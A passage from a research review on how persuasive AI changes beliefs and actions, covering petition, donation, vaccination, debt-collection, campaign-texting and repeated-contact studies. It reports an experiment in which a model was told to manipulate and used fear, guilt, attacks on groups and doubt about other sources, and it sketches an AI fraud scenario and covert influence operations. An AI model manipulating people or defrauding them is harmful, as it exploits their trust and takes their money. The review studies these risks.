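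*Scaling Nudges* found something similar for vaccination reminders, but could only infer how motivated people were. The petition experiments measured people's views directly beforehand, so they test the idea more cleanly. The petition researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but they did check that the result wasn't caused by supporters having no room left on the rating scale.

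Unlike a reminder, an AI in conversation can respond to whatever is holding a supporter back. But the people it gets to act may be the same ones who would have acted after a good reminder. None of these experiments tested an AI that asked people to sign without giving an argument, so it is uncertain how much the conversation itself adds.

### Raising money against professionals

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested direct requests for money in their comparison of AI with expert persuaders. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants talked by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve.

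People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus, or about 21p more each, than a control group who had chatted about something non-political. The canvassers raised giving by only 6.6 points. The AI's lead was 14.7 points (interval 11.3 to 18.1), both because more people gave something and because those who gave made larger gifts.

The AI's effect was more than four times the 4.9 points in the first petition experiment. The model, the charity and the size of the bonus all differed. The request also differed, and an experiment on signing petitions is a poor test of how much money an AI can raise.

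Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of motivating a donor the researchers asked about. The largest gaps were in helping people plan to give and in building their commitment. These ratings are weak evidence of how the AI succeeded, because someone who has just been won over may rate everything about the conversation highly. The canvassers could communicate only by typing, so they might have done better in person.

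About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new donation. The gap between them was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at least two-thirds of the AI's original lead had probably disappeared.

Even so, some of the AI's effect may have remained. In the experiments on attitudes, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. If its effect on donations had shrunk by the same proportion, about 3p of the original 21p would be left. The original experiment measured the AI's effect only to within about 5p, so a follow-up of the same people would easily miss an effect of 3p.

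The charity still kept the money from the first conversation. But the follow-up gives reason to doubt that one conversation makes people more generous donors who will give again when someone else asks.

### A harder comparison

The petition and donation experiments compared a persuasive conversation with an irrelevant one. In Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro, published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues made the test harder by giving the control group one-sided cards to read. In the finance experiments, for example, people decided how to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. The cards gave three points in favour of one fund and three against the other, while the model argued for one fund in a conversation of at least five exchanges.

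The 10,101 participants could then take two actions related to their topic. The table shows how many did so after reading the cards or talking with one of the two versions of the model.

| Action | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Policy: donate part of a bonus | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Finance: ask to see an adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
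| Finance: invest a bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Health: ask to see an adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Health: give up part of a bonus to try a supplement | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

Only the effects on signing the policy petition and investing the bonus were statistically significant. The other differences, including those for both health actions, all favoured the model, but chance could explain them. On health, the model was compared with unusually persuasive cards, and it also seems to have argued badly. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other topics, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stick too closely to its instructions.

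In finance, beliefs changed much more than actions. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 35% switched preference after reading the cards and 62% after talking with the model that was given only a goal. That difference of 27 percentage points compares with 8 points for investing the bonus and 2 for asking to see an adviser.

The two significant results are also harder to interpret than they look. The survey offered each person a petition that matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if it supported the side the model or the cards had favoured. A change of opinion could therefore raise the count without making anyone more willing to sign. In finance, people invested their bonus in the split they had chosen. Talking through the options may have made them more confident in their own choice, which isn't the same as getting them to make the choice the model favoured.

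Indian participants were more willing than British and American ones to act on policy and health, even though fewer of them became more firmly convinced. This comparison combines people who talked with the model and people who read the cards, so it reflects differences between the participants and not necessarily in how AI affected them. Still, a measure of belief would again have given the wrong idea about action.

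### Did manipulative tactics help?

Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies on policy when told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% without that instruction. If the tactics worked, the version told to manipulate should have got more people to act, but the share of people who took each of the six actions did not differ detectably between the two versions.

The experiments could have missed a modest benefit. In investing, for example, the measured difference was 2.4 points, but the true difference could be about 6. In the health experiments, 55% of people who had preferred the other supplement changed their preference after talking with the model told to manipulate, compared with 41% for the model with only a goal. So manipulation may have helped to change minds on health, although it didn't lead noticeably more people to try the supplement.

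The link between individual tactics and success was inconsistent. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, but conversations in which the model attacked another group or cast doubt on other sources of information tended to change beliefs more. Akbulut and colleagues tested many such correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

Another language model counted the tactics. Its labels matched expert judgements on about 95% of clear examples, but matched those of human raters on only 57% of replies chosen because they were hard to classify. The figures of 30.3% and 8.8% are therefore approximate, though the gap between them is too wide to come from a few borderline cases. They also cover only the policy conversations, so they don't show how often the model being studied used these tactics on health, where its instructions affected beliefs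 most.

Even the model given only a goal used a manipulative tactic in about one reply in eleven. The experiment therefore shows that more manipulation brought little extra action, but not how well the model would have done with none.

### When people ask for advice

In all these experiments the AI pursued a goal that someone else had chosen, but many people go to AI for advice of their own accord. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They asked 2,302 British adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies.

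Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem with the model said they had followed its advice. The model also made suggestions to people who had talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed those. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who reported following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People reported following advice that was hard to reverse or had serious consequences almost as often as low-stakes advice.

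These percentages may overstate how much the advice changed behaviour. People reported their own behaviour, and some may have said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. More importantly, the trial didn't measure how many people would have done the same thing without the advice. Someone who already planned to talk to their manager about their workload could truthfully report following a model's advice to do so. The 16-percentage-point gap doesn't solve this problem, because it compares advice about different parts of life.

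Following the advice brought no lasting advantage in wellbeing. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice did report better wellbeing than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

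The trial used one conversation with people who were mostly not in crisis, so it provides little evidence about heavy users or people in distress. The researchers also used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, so it is unknown whether people would follow bad advice as readily as they say they followed ordinary advice.

### From cheap acts to costly ones

Signing a petition takes a minute and needs no follow-up. A trial in China is a better guide to more demanding acts. Most parents there have to pay for the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. A dose of the Chinese version cost $48, and an imported dose cost $183. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes to get a chatbot or carry on as usual, and analysed results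 for 2,671 parents of unvaccinated girls.

After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot classes had booked the vaccine for their daughter or had her vaccinated, compared with 1.8% in the other classes. Nearly half of the parents in the chatbot classes had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% in the other classes. Yet the chatbot had no detectable effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine.

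As in the petition experiments, people acted more without becoming more convinced. About three-quarters of the parents were willing to vaccinate before the trial. The chatbot improved parents' knowledge, but they also asked it about prices, appointments and where to find the vaccine. The answers could help a willing parent act without changing their opinion.

Most of the gain was in bookings, some of which parents may later have cancelled. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received a dose by the end of the two weeks, compared with one in the comparison group. The comparison group also got no new reminder, so a reminder alone might have produced part of the gain. Even so, this is better evidence than the small vaccine trial in Hong Kong, because the researchers assigned the chatbot at random and tested it on far more people.

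Repaying a debt costs money and requires repeated payments. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that used AI and human callers to collect late payments. Borrowers were randomly assigned to AI or human callers until the fifth day after a missed payment, and people then made all the calls. By that day, the AI callers had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. Most of the gap closed after people took over, but 0.8 points remained after a month and hardly shrank over the following 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each later payment.

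This may be partly because people feel less bound by what they tell a machine. In the first call they answered, fewer borrowers promised to pay when the caller was an AI than when it was a human, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. The AI callers date from around 2021 and were much cruder than the models in the recent persuasion experiments, so these results don't show how well a current model would do. But a better argument may not get people to keep their promises. In the six-month exercise trial, people also did more with a human partner than with a simulated one.

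The petition and donation results are good evidence that AI can get people to do something small right after a conversation. But participants had no time to forget, nothing else to do first, and little to lose, so the studies didn't test most of what stops people from acting later. The effects on signing therefore don't show that AI can get people to diet, exercise regularly or make loan payments for years.

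Some harmful acts, such as giving away a password or approving a payment, are as quick as signing a petition. The recent experiments are a closer match for these acts, although people may hesitate more over their savings than over a £1 bonus. The advice trial offers only limited reassurance that they would, because people said they followed serious advice about as often as trivial advice. An act that takes more effort can also begin with an easy step. The parents in China could book a vaccination in a few minutes, and they then had an appointment whether or not they spoke to the chatbot again.

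## Can persuasive AI reach enough people for its effects to matter?

The experiments on opinions, petitions and donations measured the effect on people who were already talking with an AI. A campaign starts with a list of phone numbers, and most of the people on it will never reply. A rough formula for how many people it changes is:

people changed = people targeted × share who engage × change per person engaged × persistence share

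Suppose a campaign texts 1,000,000 people and 2% of them, or 20,000, talk with its AI. If the conversations change 10% of those people, that makes 2,000. If 14% of the change lasts, as in the ten-month follow-up on opinions, 280 people remain changed. This is a simplification, because the 14% came from average ratings, not a count of people. For a one-off act, such as signing a petition, the change doesn't need to last, so the figure stays at 2,000.

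| Change to the assumptions | People still changed after ten months | People who did a one-off act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 2,000 |
| The AI changes 20 in 100 instead of 10 | 560 | 4,000 |
| 28% of the change lasts instead of 14% | 560 | 2,000 |
| 20% of people talk instead of 2% | 2,800 | 20,000 |
| 0.9% of people talk instead of 2% | 126 | 900 |

Doubling any factor in the formula doubles the result, so the most important factor is the one that varies most. AI moved opinions only about one and a half times as far as elite debaters did, while the share of people who engage ranges from under 1% to nearly everyone. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) makes the same argument about digital content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely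 tens of times as persuasive as an average one.

### Paid attention

Researchers usually avoid the problem of reach by paying people to take part. In the comparison of AI with expert persuaders, participants earned about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, or nearly £3 each. Hackenburg and colleagues also excluded people who failed an engagement check, and they acknowledge that such long conversations would be hard to get outside a paid survey. Discussing the petition conversations, which took about seven minutes, they suggest that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique.

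Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to recruit people more realistically, by buying Meta advertisements that offered $1 to anyone who would talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. Even with payment, only 0.9% had anything like a conversation, and more than a quarter of those who started stopped after one message.

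Judging by the transcripts, the people who did talk were also less willing to engage than the paid survey participants. So outside the laboratory, persuasive AI may reach fewer people and also change each person less. The advertisements came from a university, which may have attracted more replies than a political campaign would.

### Small effects in real campaigns

Field experiments on ordinary campaigning give reason to expect only small effects from persuasive AI. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and concluded that it had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Earlier research cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found similarly that advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

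Getting people to vote at all is a different task, but the effects are also small. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* describes a test of letters sent to voters before a state court election. One kind of letter raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points in a group where 33% would have voted without it. Another kind raised turnout by 0.1 points, too little to interpret, in a group where 69% would have voted without it.

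AI conversations could look just as weak in a field experiment. If 2% of the people on a list talk with an AI and it changes 10% of them, the average effect across the list is 0.2 percentage points. A large laboratory effect and a tiny field effect would then be consistent, because they are averages over different groups of people. But low engagement is probably not the only reason campaigns achieve so little. Many voters in a general election have firm loyalties, and the AI chatbots in the American presidential experiment moved voting intentions by only about 2 points, even among people who were paid to talk.

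### What does it cost to persuade one voter?

Before estimating costs, Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with more than 10,000 Americans. Chatbots persuaded people about as well as the kind of videos campaigns use. In the first experiment, for example, both raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later.

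The researchers then divided the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect on that person. A YouTube advertisement costs about 5 cents per viewer, the highest price campaign professionals gave them. They assumed the advertisement would have only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, or 0.05 percentage points instead of 5. That gives $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100 per persuaded voter. But they assumed the chatbots would keep their full effect of 5 percentage points.

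The last row of the table adds a hypothetical case in which people come to the chatbot without any advertising or payment, so the only cost is the 5 cents of computing.

| How people are reached | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
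| Chatbot, through an advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| Chatbot, if people came by themselves | $0.05 | 5 pp | $1 |

Nearly all the cost of AI persuasion in these estimates comes from finding people to talk to. The survey site is the cheapest source of people but also the smallest. It had about 110,000 active American users, so talking with every one of them would win about 5,500 votes. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million adults would produce an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

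The finding that chatbots are cheaper than advertisements depends on assuming that different shares of their experimental effects survive in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts what share of an advertisement's effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%. At 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any chatbot they tested. If advertisements and chatbots kept the same share of their effects, chatbots would cost 48 to 74 times as much per persuaded voter, whatever that share was.

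It is fair to treat chatbots and advertisements somewhat differently, because a person who decides to reply to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than one who is waiting for a video to start. But if the median expert is right about advertisements, chatbots at these recruitment costs would be more expensive than advertisements even if they lost none of their effect.

Newer models are more persuasive, but that lowers the $74 estimate only modestly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a repeat of the comparison in August 2025. On the tuition question, four newer chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, against 13.5 for a short campaign-style video. A gain of that size would cut the estimate to about $50, whereas it would fall to about $1 if people came to the chatbot on their own.

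The choice of model and instructions also matters less than reach, since each changed the effect less than twofold. In a second experiment that November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information reduced its effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, although the same instruction had worked best in the large British study.

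### Campaigns that text voters with AI

In the spring of 2026, the group Defend Our Courts tried AI conversations on a real electorate. To help Chris Taylor, a liberal judge, win a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, it hired Convos, which makes chatbots for campaigns. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The message came from a self-described virtual assistant that offered to answer questions about Taylor. Over 10,000 people, or about 0.9%, replied in less than three weeks, according to Deseret News (2026).

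Taylor won easily, but without a comparison group the result can't show whether the chatbot helped. If the conversations won Taylor the votes of 2 to 10 in every 100 people, they added between 200 and 1,000 votes. Campaigns can hold that many conversations without AI. The Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025) reports that the party's canvassers and callers had 25,605 one-to-one conversations with voters in the state's 2025 court race.

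Figures from Vector Political, which sells AI texting to campaigns, also come to about 1%. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that by July the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The firm's Marty Santalucia says that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, or 0.5% to 2% of everyone texted. All these counts come from organisations that benefit from looking successful, so the 2% in the worked example is more likely too high than too low.

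According to Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist whom Javaid interviewed, a person nearly always writes the first text, and the AI takes over only when someone answers. However persuasive the AI is, it can't persuade the 99% who never reply. It can easily answer those who do. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day, and that a growing number of campaigns used them before the November midterm elections.

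The formula also leaves out resentment among people who don't reply, which matters more when so few engage. If 1% of a million people talk with the AI and it persuades 10% of them, the campaign gains 1,000 supporters. But if the message annoys one in 1,000 of the rest enough to change sides, the campaign loses 990. There is no evidence that people switch at that rate out of annoyance, but a campaign couldn't rule it out by reading its chatbot's transcripts, which leave out everyone who didn't reply.

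Measuring the average effect on everyone texted would take an enormous trial. If 1% of people engage and the effect on them is 10 points, the average effect is 0.1 points, and reliably detecting that would take nearly 4 million people in each group. A campaign could run a much smaller trial to measure the effect on people who reply, randomly assigning half of them to the persuasive chatbot and half to one that only explains how to vote. With 10,000 people, this could detect an effect of about 3 points if everyone later answered a survey, though it would miss any resentment among people who ignored the text.

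Some covert influence operations reportedly converse with the public too. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse, but they do not estimate how many people such operations have persuaded. An operation's accounts or transcripts can show that it used AI, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

A more informative test was planned for Brazil's October 2026 elections. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomized field experiment on whether short AI conversations on WhatsApp, the country's main messaging service, weaken conspiracy beliefs among people who distrust electoral institutions. The experiment would test AI in an ordinary messaging app during a real election, although on people who had agreed to take part.

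### Chatbots that people open by choice

The 1% limit applies to people a campaign has to interrupt. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections.

Ten per cent of the roughly 260 million American adults is 26 million people. If a slant in an AI's answers changed the vote of one in 500 of them, it would change 52,000 votes. A campaign would have to text 52 million people to change as many, if 1% of them engaged with its AI and the AI changed the votes of 10 in 100 of those who did.

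The one in 500 is only an illustration, and the true figure could be close to zero. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, models moved people much less when they discussed a topic naturally than when they were told to argue for one side. So the effects in most persuasion experiments can't be applied to ordinary answers. The people who ask may also be harder to move. Americans who know little about politics are the least likely to use voter guides, and if the same is true of chatbots, their users will mostly have firmer views.

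A campaign can put its message into these answers only if it has some influence over the chatbot. The company that makes the chatbot has that influence, and so would anyone who secretly gained control of it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could also favour one side in a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the same AI.

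### Attention, access and rivals

Cheap AI conversation may make people's attention harder to get. Americans received an estimated 15 billion political texts in 2022, or about 50 for every phone, according to Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control* (2024). Jessica Alter, who helps Democratic campaigns with digital marketing, told Javaid that such texts worked until campaigns overused them. If AI makes texting worthwhile for more campaigns, each may get fewer replies.

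Platforms can also keep persuaders out by checking who is behind an account, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect these checks to become more common as AI improves. Laws in North Dakota and California add another obstacle by requiring campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. Labels made little difference to how much paid readers were persuaded, but a voter who sees the label on an unexpected text can choose not to reply.

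Rivals can use the same tools. If one campaign's AI wins over 1,000 voters and its opponent's wins over 900, 1,900 people have changed their minds but the margin has moved by only 100. The effects won't cancel out as much if one side has better AI or starts sooner. Experts told Javaid that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. Cheap persuasion could also narrow an existing gap, for instance by letting a small charity compete with one that can afford professional canvassers.

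Some persuaders, such as fraudsters, have no organised opponent and don't need a majority. Suppose a fraudster texts a million people, 1% reply, and an AI persuades one in 100 of those to hand over their savings. A hundred people would lose their savings, even though the success rate of one in 10,000 would be too small to matter in most elections.

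## Would repeated contact with the same AI stop the effect from fading?

Hardly anyone replies to a campaign's chatbot, but many people use their own AI assistant every day. Even if most of one conversation's effect fades within a month, the next conversation could add to what is left.

Suppose each conversation moves a person's opinion by e points, and a share r of the total effect survives until the next one. After many conversations, the effect levels off at:

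long-run effect = e + er + er² + … = e / (1 − r)

Suppose each conversation adds 10 points (e = 10) and 40% of the effect remains when the next one starts (r = 0.4), about the share that remained after a month in the large British study. The effect is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second (10 new points plus 4 left over) and 15.6 after the third, and it levels off at about 16.7. From then on, it drops to about 6.7 points just before each new conversation. The effect of each conversation still fades as fast as before, but the next one replaces what was lost.

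The formula assumes that the person's opinion has room to keep moving, that they don't get bored, and that they don't pick up counter-arguments that make later conversations less convincing. If boredom alone made each new conversation work half as well as the last, adding 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, the effect would never rise above its initial 10 points and would eventually disappear. The table shows the effect in points, with one conversation a month.

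| Month | Only one conversation | Each works as well as the first | Each works half as well as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 16.2 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 16.6 | 1.2 |

The result also depends on the gap between conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% of the AI's effect remained after ten months, so repeating a 10-point conversation every ten months would build up to only 11.6 points. Monthly conversations could build up to more than 16.7 points if decay slows after the first month, as the one-month and ten-month results suggest. If 40% of each conversation's effect remains after a month, and 89% of what remains is kept each month after that, 12 monthly conversations would add up to about 36 points. This calculation assumes that every conversation adds 10 points, but someone who has already moved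 30 points has probably heard the best arguments, so later conversations should add less.

To test the formula, researchers would need a control group and an AI that argues for the same view with the same people many times. The longitudinal studies so far test only parts of this.

### A second dose two months later

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested a booster conversation. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four speaking avatars, to type to a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, an ordinary woman, and likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson. Participants then made four choices between a product with less packaging and one with more, without buying anything.

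Right after the conversation, people who had talked to an avatar made 0.4 to 0.6 more greener choices out of four than people who had no conversation. The text chatbot had no detectable effect. About two months later, 287 people returned, some of whom had done another session in between. Only those who had talked to the whale avatar were still detectably ahead of the control group, by 0.66 choices. The estimates for the other avatars were still positive, at 0.26 to 0.45, so their effects hadn't necessarily disappeared.

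The booster conversation then had no detectable effect on any group. This is weak evidence against boosters, because half of the whale group had already picked the greener product in all four pairs and couldn't improve. The control group had also improved, from 1.98 greener choices at the start to 2.71 at the follow-up, perhaps because people had worked out the task's purpose. A booster test needs a measure that leaves people more room to change.

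*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger dataset, with four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults. Each person talked with the same model every week about climate change, anxiety over maths or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated from 1 to 100 how much it had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their initial arguments. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would give to a relevant charity rather than keep.

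Carrillo and colleagues published their data but did not report whether the change in opinions grew or shrank from week to week. Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret. The study had no control group, and the researchers instructed the models to point out fallacies, not to argue for a particular view. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, so people who got bored or annoyed are probably missing from the data.

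### When a friendly AI becomes familiar

An AI that people like might hold their attention for longer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked with a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The warmer versions joked, talked about themselves and behaved as if they wanted a relationship, while the colder ones were formal and avoided these behaviours.

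In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warmth and partly because they had come to like the colder versions more. The warmer versions also lifted people's mood more after each conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month too. At the end of the month, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health or to loneliness and social connection.

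The pleasure wore off, much as people stopped responding to the HeartSteps walking prompts, but the attachment did not. People who talked with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average. The sadness grew over the month for everyone, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access to the AI. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern.

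Reliance may matter more to a persuader than affection. The researchers randomly assigned some people to discuss personal and emotional matters and others to discuss British policy. Those who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more, where reliance meant wanting to bring it their problems, acting on its advice or using its information. The gap between the groups grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

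One result looks like a belief building up through repeated contact. After the month of daily conversations, people who had talked with the warmer versions believed more strongly that AI is conscious, by about 5 points, than people who had talked with the less warm versions. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth made no detectable difference to this belief a month later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so the comparison only suggests that repeated contact mattered. It also doesn't show how long the belief lasts once daily contact stops. The warmer versions simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of their own, but they weren't trying to persuade people that AI is conscious.

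### Do memory and trust act as boosters?

An assistant with a memory can refer to last week's conversation, which might make its advice more convincing. In the four-week trial, people rated the model's memory at 84 out of 100 if it had access to their earlier conversations and 33 if it didn't. Yet access made no detectable difference to how engaging or helpful they found the model, or to their wellbeing.

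*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a shorter trial from Google DeepMind, looked more closely at memory and advice. It analysed data from 992 people who talked with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a control group's model received no information about them.

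Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the model, found it more competent and said they were more willing to take its advice, though willingness rose by only about 0.08 standard deviations a day. Personalisation didn't make people feel closer. After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, though the gap narrowed later.

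Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a model that seems to know them too soon. But on the first day, the memory group's model had no earlier conversations to draw on, only the instruction to personalise its replies. The wording of that instruction may therefore have put people off.

The study also tested whether people would accept bad suggestions from the AI, by having it propose unusual uses for a household object. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the control group. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, though that comparison was unplanned.

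Daily contact with an AI may have made other people's advice less appealing. In the control and memory groups, participants were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice after the five days than before. If that continued for months, they might hear fewer counter-arguments, and the AI's influence might fade more slowly. The trial didn't measure whether anyone consulted their friends less, so this is an inference. All participants talked with an AI, so we also can't tell how their answers would have changed without one.

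Trust seems to depend less on familiarity than on whether people find out when the AI is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

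Across the experiments, people who got this feedback ended up adopting the AI's answer 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a bad record did not make people less likely to adopt the AI's answer.

Trust was also high from the start. In the first experiment, which gave people feedback, when an always-right AI disagreed with them, they changed their minds 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. With an always-wrong AI, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly rely on the AI at first and pull back when they see it make mistakes, rather than slowly learning to trust it.

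That means trust may not strengthen the effect much over time, because most of the trust is already there in the first conversation. But trust also may not fade on topics where nobody tells people the right answer, such as politics or how to handle a difficult relative. The experiment can't settle this, because a few short conversations about physics and probability differ too much from months of use.

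### Relying on AI for judgment

People who use an AI to check facts might learn to do it themselves, or they might stop trying. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items were real or fabricated. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

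| Change in accuracy | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| During the first session's conversations | +22.4 |
| During the second session's conversations | +15.3 |
| During the third session's conversations | +26.1 |
| On new items judged after the conversations, first session to third | −15.3 |
| On items judged before the conversations, first session to third | −6.8 (may be chance) |

The AI was about as persuasive in the third session as in the first. This is the best evidence so far that later conversations don't have to be less persuasive, although each session covered different news items and the AI always argued for the truth.

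Meanwhile, people got worse at judging new items without help, almost entirely because they increasingly took fabricated stories for real. But the decline was largest just after they had used the AI. At the start of the third session, before they talked with the AI again, their accuracy was only 6.8 points below its original level, a difference that could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues think short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the drop.

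The study had no group that judged news for four weeks without an AI, so boredom with the task could have caused some of the decline. Also, 28 of the 105 people recruited dropped out. But the study does show that people were no better at judging news for themselves after three sessions of good corrections. A lasting loss of skill is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

The chatbot's teaching style may matter. People tended to be better at spotting fabricated news before each session's conversations if their chatbot asked guiding questions, and worse if it gave the answer away at the start. These are exploratory correlations from a small study, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well.

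If people do lose the habit of checking, an AI that later argued for something false would meet less resistance. Nobody in this study faced that situation, because the researchers had removed the news items that the AI got wrong.

### Changing behaviour without changing minds

An assistant that shops, books or filters for its user can also set defaults, which work without keeping anyone persuaded.

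Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, already do some of this work. They can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December, a Dot can also detect a rise in the user's internet bill and look for a better deal, or check several websites for flats within a budget. The user may never see the deals and flats that the agent leaves out.

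For now, users must approve the purchases that OpenAI's agents make. They review the items and the total, choose a card and authorise the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI aims to give the agents more control over time.

Approval protects people from purchases they don't want, but it doesn't stop the agent's first suggestion from acting as a default. Suppose 1,000 people ask their assistants to renew their home insurance, and 200 of them would have chosen a particular insurer without any suggestion. The assistants suggest that insurer to everyone. If 600 people approve without looking further, and the other 400 choose it at the original rate of 20%, 680 people end up with the insurer. That is 480 more than before, even if nobody's opinion of the company has improved.

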